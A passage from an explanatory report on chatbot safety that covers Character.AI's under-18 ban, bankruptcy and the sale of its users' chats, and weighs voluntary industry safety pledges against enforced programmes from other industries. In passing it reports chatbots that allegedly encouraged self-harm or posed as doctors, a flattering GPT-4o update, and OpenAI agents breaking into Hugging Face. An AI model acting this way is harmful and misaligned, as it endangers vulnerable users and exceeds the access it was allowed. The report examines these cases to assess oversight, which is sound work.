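Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, told TechCrunch that earlier safety changes had driven away much of the under-18 audience. He expected that the ban would disappoint many of the remaining teenagers and that more would leave. He also said that minors made up less than 10% of users. That figure relied on self-reported ages, so the true share was probably higher.

Few announced safeguards have lost a developer so much of its audience. OpenAI and Meta were both keeping their teenage users, so the company did not copy the ban from a rival. It adopted the ban a year after Garcia sued, while regulators were investigating and investors were hard to find. A company in that position has reason to act, because a safer product may reduce both its future liability and a buyer's doubts.

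### Did safety kill the company?

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after the ban. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that Adams blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". A developer that did not want to restrict its own product could point to this sequence as a warning.

Adams's declaration gives a different picture. It is sworn evidence from someone with access to the accounts, although he is also a restructuring adviser who took over from a chief executive hired by Disney. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) takes the declaration's computing costs from 404 Media, where Koebler writes. The monthly average for 2026 below is the reported January to August total of $56.1 million divided by eight. The revenue figures for 2024 and August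 2026 also come from the declaration, and the mid-2025 figure is one-twelfth of the yearly rate in PYMNTS's report.

| Period | Computing cost per month | Revenue per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million | $0.6 million in January, from subscriptions |
| 2025 | $10 million | About $2.5 million in mid-2025 |
| January to August 2026 | $7 million | $5.3 million in August, the highest ever |

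In every period, computing alone cost more per month than the company earned in its best month. In 2024, before the ban and mostly before Garcia's suit, it cost more than twice as much. Pay and benefits added $19.7 million in the first eight months of 2026, or about $2.5 million a month, bringing the total with computing to about $9.5 million a month. Those two costs alone would have left the company with a loss of more than $4 million in its best month.

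Its actual operating loss was $8 million to $9 million a month, so at most about half of the loss came from costs other than computing and pay. Those costs include lawyers, marketing, offices and outside services such as age checks, and the reported totals do not break them down. Some of the spending on computing and pay also went on safety, because filters need processors and reviewers need salaries. But a filter usually needs much less computing than the chatbot whose replies it checks.

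Monthly revenue reached a record $5.3 million nine months after the ban took full effect, so any revenue lost to the ban did not prevent growth. That is about $64 million a year, well above the $50 million the company had hoped to reach by the end of 2025, though it got there late. Subscriptions brought in $2.8 million of the monthly revenue, which Adams attributed partly to more marketing, and advertising brought in most of the rest.

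Keeping teenagers might have raised revenue further, but it might also have widened the gap between revenue and costs. The audience fell from 20 million monthly users in early 2025 to about 12 million, the figure given in the declaration. If the ban caused the whole fall, and the missing users would have brought in and cost as much per person as the others, restoring them would raise monthly revenue from $5.3 million to $8.8 million and computing costs from $7 million to $11.7 million. The monthly shortfall on computing alone would grow from $1.7 million to $2.9 million.

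This calculation is rough. An extra user may cost less than the average one if a company has spare computing capacity, but teenagers have less money for subscriptions. The ban probably did not cause the whole fall, since the 8 million lost users are 40% of the earlier audience, four times the share that Anand said were minors. The company had also added advertisements and moved to cheaper chips and models, which may have driven adults away.

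The company also spent money on lawyers and on answering regulators, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle the families' suits. BNN Bloomberg reported that Kentucky alleged the company's chatbots had encouraged users to cut, starve or kill themselves, and that Pennsylvania alleged they had posed as doctors. Those costs came from what the product had allegedly done under the safeguards in place before the ban, so they should not be counted as costs of the ban.

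The legal problems may have done the most damage to the company's funding. According to Rijo, lawsuits and regulators scared investors away. The company had never covered its costs, so it needed investors to fund its losses. Koebler writes that the company called its business unsustainable even without the legal problems. He also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic, which have heavy computing costs too, kept raising new money, while Google and Meta can use advertising income from other products.

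Character.AI needed rescuing because computing was so expensive, and no investor rescued it partly because of the lawsuits. Stronger safeguards at the start would not have made the business profitable, but they might have prevented some of those suits and given the company more time to try to make a profit.

The shortage of money also changed the product. Adams wrote that the company reduced its losses by using cheaper chips, adapting freely available models and cutting staff. Many other employees left because they doubted it would survive. Each new model needs tests of how it responds to a distressed user, and a shrinking company has fewer people to run them. A lack of investment can therefore weaken safety even if investors ask for nothing.

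### What the buyers wanted

Disney sent Character.AI a letter in September 2025 demanding that it stop using Disney's characters. Disney complained about copyright, and also said that chatbots that were sexually exploitative or dangerous to children harmed its reputation. Character.AI then removed characters. A business partner or rights holder can thus force a change quickly, but only to protect its own property, so Disney would have had no claim over sexual conversation with a character it didn't own.

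A year later Disney, which had already hired some of the company's staff, bid $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its technology. The offer was a "stalking horse", an opening bid that others could try to beat. The licence covers code for training and safety but no user data or finished models, according to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*. Disney was not buying the chatbot service, so it had little reason to set terms for how the service treats its users.

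A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition made the opening bid for the service itself, at $10 million. Its owners had set it up on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but that the judge made disclosure a condition of the auction. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The proposed deal put no privacy limits on the buyer, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

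State attorneys general made demands that the bidders had not. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that on 14 October they told the court any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reported that they also wanted any buyer to honour users' opt-outs. In November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the planned auction.

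The sale would have included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to users registered as minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that, according to the attorneys general, the data also included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Records made to protect vulnerable users were therefore part of what was for sale. The attorneys general also pointed out that the company had promised in its privacy policy not to sell personal information.

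Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid that Character.AI valued at more than $32 million. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. The two bids total about 5% of the 2023 valuation.

The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The attorneys general had demanded protection for those users, and their objection is the most likely reason for the exclusion. The cash price still more than doubled during the auction, so children's chats were probably not what made the service valuable. The buyer may still receive the accounts of minors who registered as adults, unless the company's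 age checks caught them.

Adults' accounts and chat histories will go to the buyer so that the service can continue. As of 5 December 2026, the sale was not final. The bankruptcy court was due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month. If the winning bidder withdraws, Immersive Holdings can buy the service instead. Smirks and Pangs has said it will maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards, but this commitment is voluntary unless the court makes it a condition of the sale.

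## What companies have promised, and how much they have done

Like Character.AI's buyer, the developers of the larger chatbots have made voluntary safety promises. Since 2023 they have signed several jointly, usually at a government's invitation.

Voluntary promises have some advantages over law. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that companies can try different ways of keeping a promise and can follow the same one in several countries. But a company can refuse to sign, sign and do nothing, do part of the work, or do it in a way nobody can verify.

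### Five properties of a useful promise

Five properties largely decide what a promise is worth to users:

- How specific it is. A promise to protect children rules out very little, while a promise to offer parental controls within a month is easy to break.
- Whether outsiders can measure it. Anyone can see whether parental controls exist, but not whether a company has "empowered" its safety staff.
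- Who signed. The companies with the riskiest products need to be among them, or they become free riders on the others' good name.
- Who checks. A company that grades its own work has an obvious reason to be generous.
- How easily a signatory can leave. Some companies can drop a promise without telling anyone, while others would have to do so in public or risk a penalty.

OpenAI's promise of parental controls in September 2025 did well on the first two, and the company met its own deadline. But OpenAI made that promise alone, and companies' joint promises are rarely as precise.

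### The White House commitments, July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies promised to have people try to make their models misbehave before release, a practice known as red-teaming, and to share information about risks. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. They would reward outsiders who reported flaws. The remaining commitments were to label AI-made images and sound, report publicly on what their models can do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

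The red-teaming commitment lists biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves, and bias, but not suicide, delusion or emotional dependence. The closest wording is in the commitment on research, where the companies "commit generally" to several aims, including "protecting children". Wang and colleagues ask what would count as keeping that promise, since blocking sexual images of children is very different from monitoring how young children use a chatbot.

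The commitments also covered only some models. The July version applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Neither wording clearly covers a new model version that is more flattering but no more capable, like the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies complied. They said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. After President Biden left office, the government rescinded his executive order on AI but left in place the commitments his administration had requested.

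### Child abuse imagery and the Seoul summit, 2024

In April 2024, a group of AI companies made the next joint promise, a much narrower one, by adopting principles against AI-generated sexual abuse images of children. According to The Star's *Tech giants agree to child safety principles around generative AI* (2024), two non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, drew up the principles. OpenAI (2024) lists ten signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI.

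The signatories agreed to remove abuse images from their training data, test whether their models could produce such images, and publish updates on their progress. These tasks are clearer than "protecting children". US law already required companies to report the abuse images they found, so the promise added to an existing duty and probably met little resistance. The promise does not cover how a chatbot should respond to a teenager who says they want to die. xAI did not sign, and in January 2026 users got its chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of women and children.

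In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

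On paper this is the strongest of the joint promises, because it has a deadline and specifies when a company should stop. But each company sets its own thresholds and can later revise them, and the commitments cover severe risks to society, such as help with building weapons, but not the risks of an intimate conversation.

Most of the large signatories published something. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies by March 2025, some of which had joined after the summit. xAI published only a draft in February, said it would revise it within three months and missed that deadline. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. This dispute was possible because the companies had never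 agreed how soon after a release they had to publish the details.

It is also unclear how voluntary the Seoul promise was. Agence Europe reported that increasingly consistent legislation had forced the companies to monitor and reduce risks. If so, some signatories were promising what they expected the law to require anyway.

### The Paris coalition and the Charter of Engagement

The first joint promise to mention emotional attachment to chatbots came in February 2025, when the Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit, and a group called everyone.ai launched a coalition on children and AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took part, as did nine governments and many charities. The Paris Peace Forum's *iRAISE (International Research-driven Alliance for AI Serving Every child)* does not list Meta, xAI or Character.AI as participants.

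The coalition warns in its founding text that a chatbot's imitation of human relationships can lead children to form "unhealthy attachments". Garcia alleges that something similar happened to her son. The participants signed up to seven broad principles, such as putting children's safety first and designing products for different ages, but they did not set a date or promise a particular safeguard. Their main task was to write shared guidelines, which Paris Peace Forum (2025) said would be "clear" and "evidence-based". A year later, in February 2026, the organisers held a panel in New Delhi. According to Paris Peace Forum (2026), the panel's message was that research, product design and policy still had to bring child safety and child development together.

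A second coalition, led by governments, produced the Charter of Engagement for Safer AI for Children. France launched the coalition with Spain and Kenya in July 2026. France Diplomatie's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) lists 18 member states. The United States is not one of them, although all the main chatbot developers discussed here are American. At the launch, France's ambassador for AI named emotional dependence first among the risks to children.

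The French presidency published its *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* on 10 November 2026. The charter sets out common principles and a shared commitment to independent research, with annexes on organising the research and evaluating and publishing the results. OpenAI signed it and pledged $2 million. In *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, the company says the researchers will control their own conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive results.

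The promise to publish is valuable because a company that pays for research may otherwise bury findings it dislikes. Independent measurements could also show whether a safeguard works, which none of the earlier promises would have done. But the sum is small, since Character.AI, a far smaller company, spent more than three times as much on computing in an average month of 2026. The research will also study how AI affects children in general rather than whether a particular signatory protects them.

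### The Joint Commitment and its audit deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting President Trump on 29 September 2026. Duball describes a four-point plan that combines internal controls with independent audits in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. An independent committee of each company's board is to review reports on those controls.

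The agreement came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and its terms deal with that kind of danger. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" on user safety, but the four points include no duties towards users in distress.

Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Asked who would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that protects consumers. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg defended the agreement as "a start".

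On 3 December 2026 Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies had since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before the standards they should be checking are settled. Neither deadline has passed, so it is too early to say whether the companies will meet them.

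Some of the same companies made another promise in Paris that November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing for advanced models. They did not agree on shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories state in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

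### How the promises compare

In the table, a promise scores 0 for a property it lacks, 1 for one it has in part and 2 for one it has in full. These scores are rough judgements, and another reader might set some of them a point higher or lower. The figure for signatories is the number of these six chatbot developers that took part: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Character.AI.

| Promise | Specific | Measurable | Signatories (of six) | Outside checks | Hard to leave | Mentions users in distress |
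|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Thorn and All Tech Is Human principles, April 2024 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Paris coalition, February 2025 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Children's unhealthy attachments |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Charter of Engagement, November 2026 | 1 | 1 | At least 1 | 1 | 0 | Children's wellbeing |

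The score of 1 for "hard to leave" means only that others would notice if a company broke its promise. A company would attract criticism if it didn't publish a progress report, weakened its safety framework, or had no auditor in January 2027. None of the promises carries its own penalty, although a company that misleads the public may face legal sanctions.

The promises most relevant to distressed users are the vaguest or the newest, and they cover only children. None of the six promises mentions adults who become suicidal or delusional while talking to a chatbot. The promises that do mention them come from individual companies. OpenAI, for example, promised in October 2025 to test future models for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies.

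Character.AI did not sign the White House commitments, the Thorn principles, the Seoul commitments or the Joint Commitment, and it did not join the 2025 coalition. Governments mostly invited companies that build the most powerful models. Character.AI had stopped building its own models, but its users spent far longer talking to its chatbots than most people spend with ChatGPT. Choosing signatories by computing power will tend to leave out companies that make companion chatbots.

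### How well companies kept the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt to measure whether companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the White House's wording. For each of the 16 signatories, they looked for public evidence up to 31 December 2024, first by hand and then with an AI search tool. A company got 1 point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met, and 0 for the rest.

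Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or about 76%. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so this agreement is weaker than it sounds. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments, which is evidence that the commitments are hard to measure.

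The average score for the 16 companies was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table shows this average and the results for the four signatories with widely used chatbots that appear most often in this history.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for AI-made content | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
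| Public reporting | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Sharing information | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 23% |
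| All 30 indicators | 83% | 80% | 77% | 67% | 53% |

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data analysis company, which gets no points in one version and full marks in the other. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point. Some of them may have kept their defences secret because describing them in detail can help a thief. Secrecy is a poor excuse for the low score on rewards for reporting flaws, because companies need to publicise a reward for it to attract reports.

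The highest average is partly a result of the scoring method. Eight companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound even though they made no models that produce either. Leaving out those automatic points lowers the overall average from 53% to about 50%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum publishes guidance on how to keep voluntary commitments, so membership may have helped. But its members are also among the richest developers and can afford larger safety teams.

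### What the scores leave out

A high score is weak evidence of how a company treated vulnerable users. At least ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, got the point for protecting children. Meta got it for working with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Wang and colleagues gave credit for useful steps whatever else a company did, so Meta received the point even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Less than eight months after the cut-off, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had permitted romantic conversations with children.

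OpenAI had also received its point for protecting children by the end of 2024. By then, according to the Raines' complaint, Adam Raine had been using ChatGPT for several months. OpenAI did not introduce parental controls until September 2025. Character.AI, which had not signed the commitments, announced its own parental controls in December 2024, two months after Garcia sued, and launched them in March 2025.

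A less noticed indicator, based on the companies' promise to empower their trust and safety teams, is more relevant. These teams deal with dangerous users and content. Only Google and Inflection got that point. The absence of public evidence in 2024 did not prove that OpenAI's team was too small, but OpenAI's low mark turned out to be a fair warning, because reporters later described how few people the company had to review disturbing conversations.

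Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what the companies had published about themselves, ignoring leaks, news reports and outside research. This made the comparison fairer because every company controlled its own evidence. But a company scored 0 for work it did without publishing, and could score 1 for poor work it described well. Companies had not promised to publish proof of their work, except under the commitment on public reporting.

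It is harder to know what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but Wang and colleagues note that they have a commercial reason to do so, since capabilities attract customers. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would use such experts.

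Early signatories averaged 69% and the September 2023 group averaged 45%. Both groups had signed more than 15 months before the scoring, and the researchers think the early group more likely scored higher because its practices already matched the commitments than because it signed first. A government that wants a successful launch will naturally start with companies that can sign without changing much.

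A better test would score the same companies on the same indicators as of early 2023, and do the same for similar companies that never signed. If the signatories improved faster, that would be some evidence that the commitments helped. The comparison would still be imperfect because companies that agree to sign may already be planning to improve. Wang and colleagues propose an easier step for future commitments, which is for companies to report within about six months what they have done on each one and what they changed because of it. Anthropic already keeps a public page that matches its commitments with its actions, although the company decides for itself what counts as a match.

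### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have made their own promises depend on what their competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the safeguards a model needs before release if it could cause catastrophic harm. The clause allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

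The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a rival's model will explain to anyone how to make a pathogen, a refusal from ChatGPT may only send the person to the rival. OpenAI's strict rules would then burden the company while preventing little harm. The company presented the requirement to stay ahead of the rival on safeguards as a way to avoid a race to the bottom.

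Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, told Fortune that the clause showed that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions. The clause also ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful major developer, since OpenAI has to be only somewhat better than that company. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, though it has a commercial interest in finding that they are not.

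The conditions do give the clause some value. A company with no such clause could weaken its policy without explanation, whereas OpenAI has promised to announce the change. In the earlier example of two firms under a norm, each firm is strict only if it thinks the other probably will be. A public announcement would at least keep a firm from loosening its rules merely because it suspects the other won't be strict. But OpenAI did not promise to become stricter when a rival does.

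Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from 2023, it had promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The 2024 version already allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. In the 2026 version, Anthropic dropped the general promise to stop even if its rivals did not, and separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

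Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it did not make sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also said that its old thresholds were hard to apply because tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed one, and that no single company could achieve some of the security it had called for.

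Anthropic replaced the promise to stop with a promise of more openness. It said it would publish safety goals, report on its progress, and assess its models' risks in a report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It said it would still consider a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the reports but told TIME he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. The old policy was meant to provide such an alarm. Outsiders can also check a promise to stop more easily than a promise to weigh the risks and explain the result. Judged by the five properties, the new policy is easier to measure in some respects, because Anthropic will publish more, but less specific about the decision that matters most.

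Supporters of the change can reasonably argue that a promise a company would abandon under pressure was never worth much, and that admitting this early is more honest, but the old promise still made it embarrassing to carry on regardless. That embarrassment was one of the few things discouraging Anthropic from breaking the promise. The company faced it once, in February 2026, and will not face it again each time it trains a more powerful model. The Seoul commitments did not prevent the change, because they let every signatory write its own framework.

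Neither policy covers conversations with people in distress, and the main argument for such clauses is much weaker for them. Instructions for a weapon are equally dangerous whichever chatbot supplies them. A suicidal teenager talking to ChatGPT depends on ChatGPT's safeguards, which can help even if Grok has none. A rival's looser safeguards would matter only if ChatGPT's stricter ones made the teenager switch. A developer that cited its competitors as a reason to weaken its crisis responses would therefore have to show that many users were leaving for less safe chatbots.

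OpenAI's 2025 revision also affected such users because the company stopped treating persuasion as one of the catastrophic risks it tracks. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its usage rules and its guidelines for model behaviour. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, objected in Fortune that persuasion can be extremely dangerous to particular people, such as children. OpenAI's persuasion tests had mostly measured whether a model could change people's opinions, so they might not have detected excessive flattery. Nine days after publishing the revision, OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

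## How a voluntary promise can be enforced

The joint promises carry no penalties of their own. Other companies can still shame or expel a member that breaks its word, customers can leave, and a court can act if the promise misled people or the product injured them. Older industries have tried most of these methods, and outsiders have measured some of the results.

### Why the worst performers gain most from joining

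People often judge an industry as a whole. In 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe how Bhopal and a few other well-publicised events damaged the reputation of every US chemical company. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from the rest of the industry.

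A joint pledge improves the reputation its members share, so even a member that does nothing benefits, and the company with the worst record gains most from looking like the rest. Economists call it adverse selection when poor performers join to hide among better ones, and moral hazard when members adopt the rules on paper but don't carry them out. King and Lenox add that membership can serve as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a member can argue that it followed accepted practice.

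Expulsion is often a weak threat. Suppose that belonging to a pledge is worth 3 to any company, in public trust and in regulation avoided. A careful company already does most of what the pledge requires, so keeping it costs 1 and the company gains 2. A careless company would have to spend 5. It would lose 2 by complying, so it joins, does nothing and gains 3. Even if the other members are certain to catch and expel it, it ends up with 0, which is better than losing 2. Expulsion takes away only what membership is worth, so it works only when membership is worth more than the cost of complying.

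Some scholars think a pledge can succeed without formal penalties. King and Lenox set out these scholars' reasons: chief executives dislike looking bad in front of their peers, managers may come to share the values in a code, and members can learn useful methods from each other. The chemical industry's programme was a good test because it relied on these informal pressures.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

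The main US chemical trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The association had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution a company should cut. Using less office paper was enough to meet the requirement to keep reducing waste.

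Members graded their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox compared members with companies outside the programme. Members reduced pollution significantly more slowly than the chemical industry as a whole, according to a Duke Chronicle (2002) account of the research. The whole industry was becoming cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production, according to Lenox. A member could therefore report real progress every year while falling behind companies that had promised nothing. The comparison gives no sign that the programme made members cleaner, but it does not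 prove that the programme slowed them down, because members may have differed from other companies in ways that also affected their pollution.

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. By one estimate, it cut accidents at members' plants by about 69% between 1988 and 2001. Members may have taken the safety codes more seriously because an explosion destroys a company's own property, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

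From 2005 the association required outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Certifiers checked that a company had the required management system, but a company with a well-documented system can still pollute. Chatbot audits could have the same weakness if auditors only confirm that a developer has a crisis policy.

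The US nuclear industry gave its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, more force. The institute could not close a plant itself, but King and Lenox report that it twice passed its own assessment of a member to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

### Age ratings for video games

US game publishers set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994, after senators threatened to create a government rating system. Its M rating means a game is suitable for people aged 17 and over. No federal law stopped a shop from selling an M-rated game to a child, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors. Keeping these games from children therefore depended on shops following a voluntary rule.

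The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tested the rule by sending children aged 13 to 16 into shops without an adult. It also had them try to buy music with a parental advisory label, which warned about explicit content but contained no instruction for shops to refuse a sale.

| Year of FTC survey | Children who could buy an M-rated game | Children who could buy labelled music |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 85% |
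| 2001 | 78% | 90% |
| 2003 | 69% | 83% |
| 2006 | 42% | 76% |
| 2008 | 20% | 56% |
| 2010 | 13% | 64% |
| 2012 | 13% | 47% |

Games probably improved so much more because their industry had a clear age rule and several companies with the power to support it. Console makers refused to license unrated games, and the large chains refused to stock them. The rating board could also fine a publisher up to $1 million for hiding content from it. Inspection and publicity cannot explain the difference, because the FTC tested both products and published both sets of results.

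In 2005, players found a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The ratings board changed the game's rating to adults only, and major chains stopped selling that version. The FTC then accused the publisher of deceiving customers about the game's content, and the publisher settled in 2006. Although the rating was voluntary, the government could enforce it as a claim about what the game contained.

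The figures measure only what happened at shop checkouts, not how many children played M-rated games. An older brother could buy the games for them, and downloads later let customers avoid shops.

### MySpace and Facebook in 2008

In January 2008, the social network MySpace agreed on safety principles with the attorneys general of 49 states and the District of Columbia. Facebook made a similar agreement that May. The companies promised dozens of changes, such as making it harder for adults to contact children they did not know and removing registered sex offenders. Texas refused to sign the MySpace agreement because it did not require the company to verify users' ages.

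The agreements were statements of principle, with no court order and no fixed penalty. Attorneys general could still ask for evidence on the promise whose results were easiest to count. In February 2009, after a subpoena from Connecticut, MySpace disclosed that it had found and removed about 90,000 registered sex offenders over two years.

The harder question of age verification went to a task force led by Harvard's Berkman Center. It reported at the end of 2008 that no single technology would solve the problem, which disappointed several attorneys general. That may have been a fair assessment at the time, but the agreements set no date for trying again. In 2023, dozens of states sued Meta, Facebook's owner, partly for collecting data from children under 13. In August 2026, 18 years after the first agreements, Meta reached a settlement that requires it to distinguish between children under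 13, teenagers and adults within a year.

The game ratings came closest of these programmes to enforcing themselves. The FTC measured the result that mattered, shops and console makers could punish a publisher without going to court, and a shop that obeyed lost only an occasional sale. Responsible Care asked members to adopt procedures and let them assess their own compliance, and the social networks' most important promise had no deadline.

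A tester posing as a suicidal teenager could check chatbots much as the FTC's shoppers checked shops, and publish each product's failure rate every year. This would work well for a rule such as "always offer a crisis line". It would work less well for emotional dependence, which builds up over weeks and which a developer cannot prevent by refusing a single request.

### Suing over a false promise

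A company makes a voluntary promise partly enforceable by publishing it. Federal and state consumer laws forbid claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. If a developer says it tested its chatbot for a month and did not, the state can challenge the false claim without showing that the developer had a duty to run the test.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. States can often seek penalties more directly.

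On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, but each sued in its own courts. Florida had brought a similar case in June. The main accusation is that OpenAI claimed without good grounds that its products were safe, while ChatGPT encouraged violence, suicide and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice.

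Several of the statements the states call misleading were voluntary. The states point to OpenAI's largely abandoned non-profit status, the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app, and a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which they say it did not keep. The accusations are unproven, but they show how a promise that carried no penalty when a company made it can be used as evidence against it years later.

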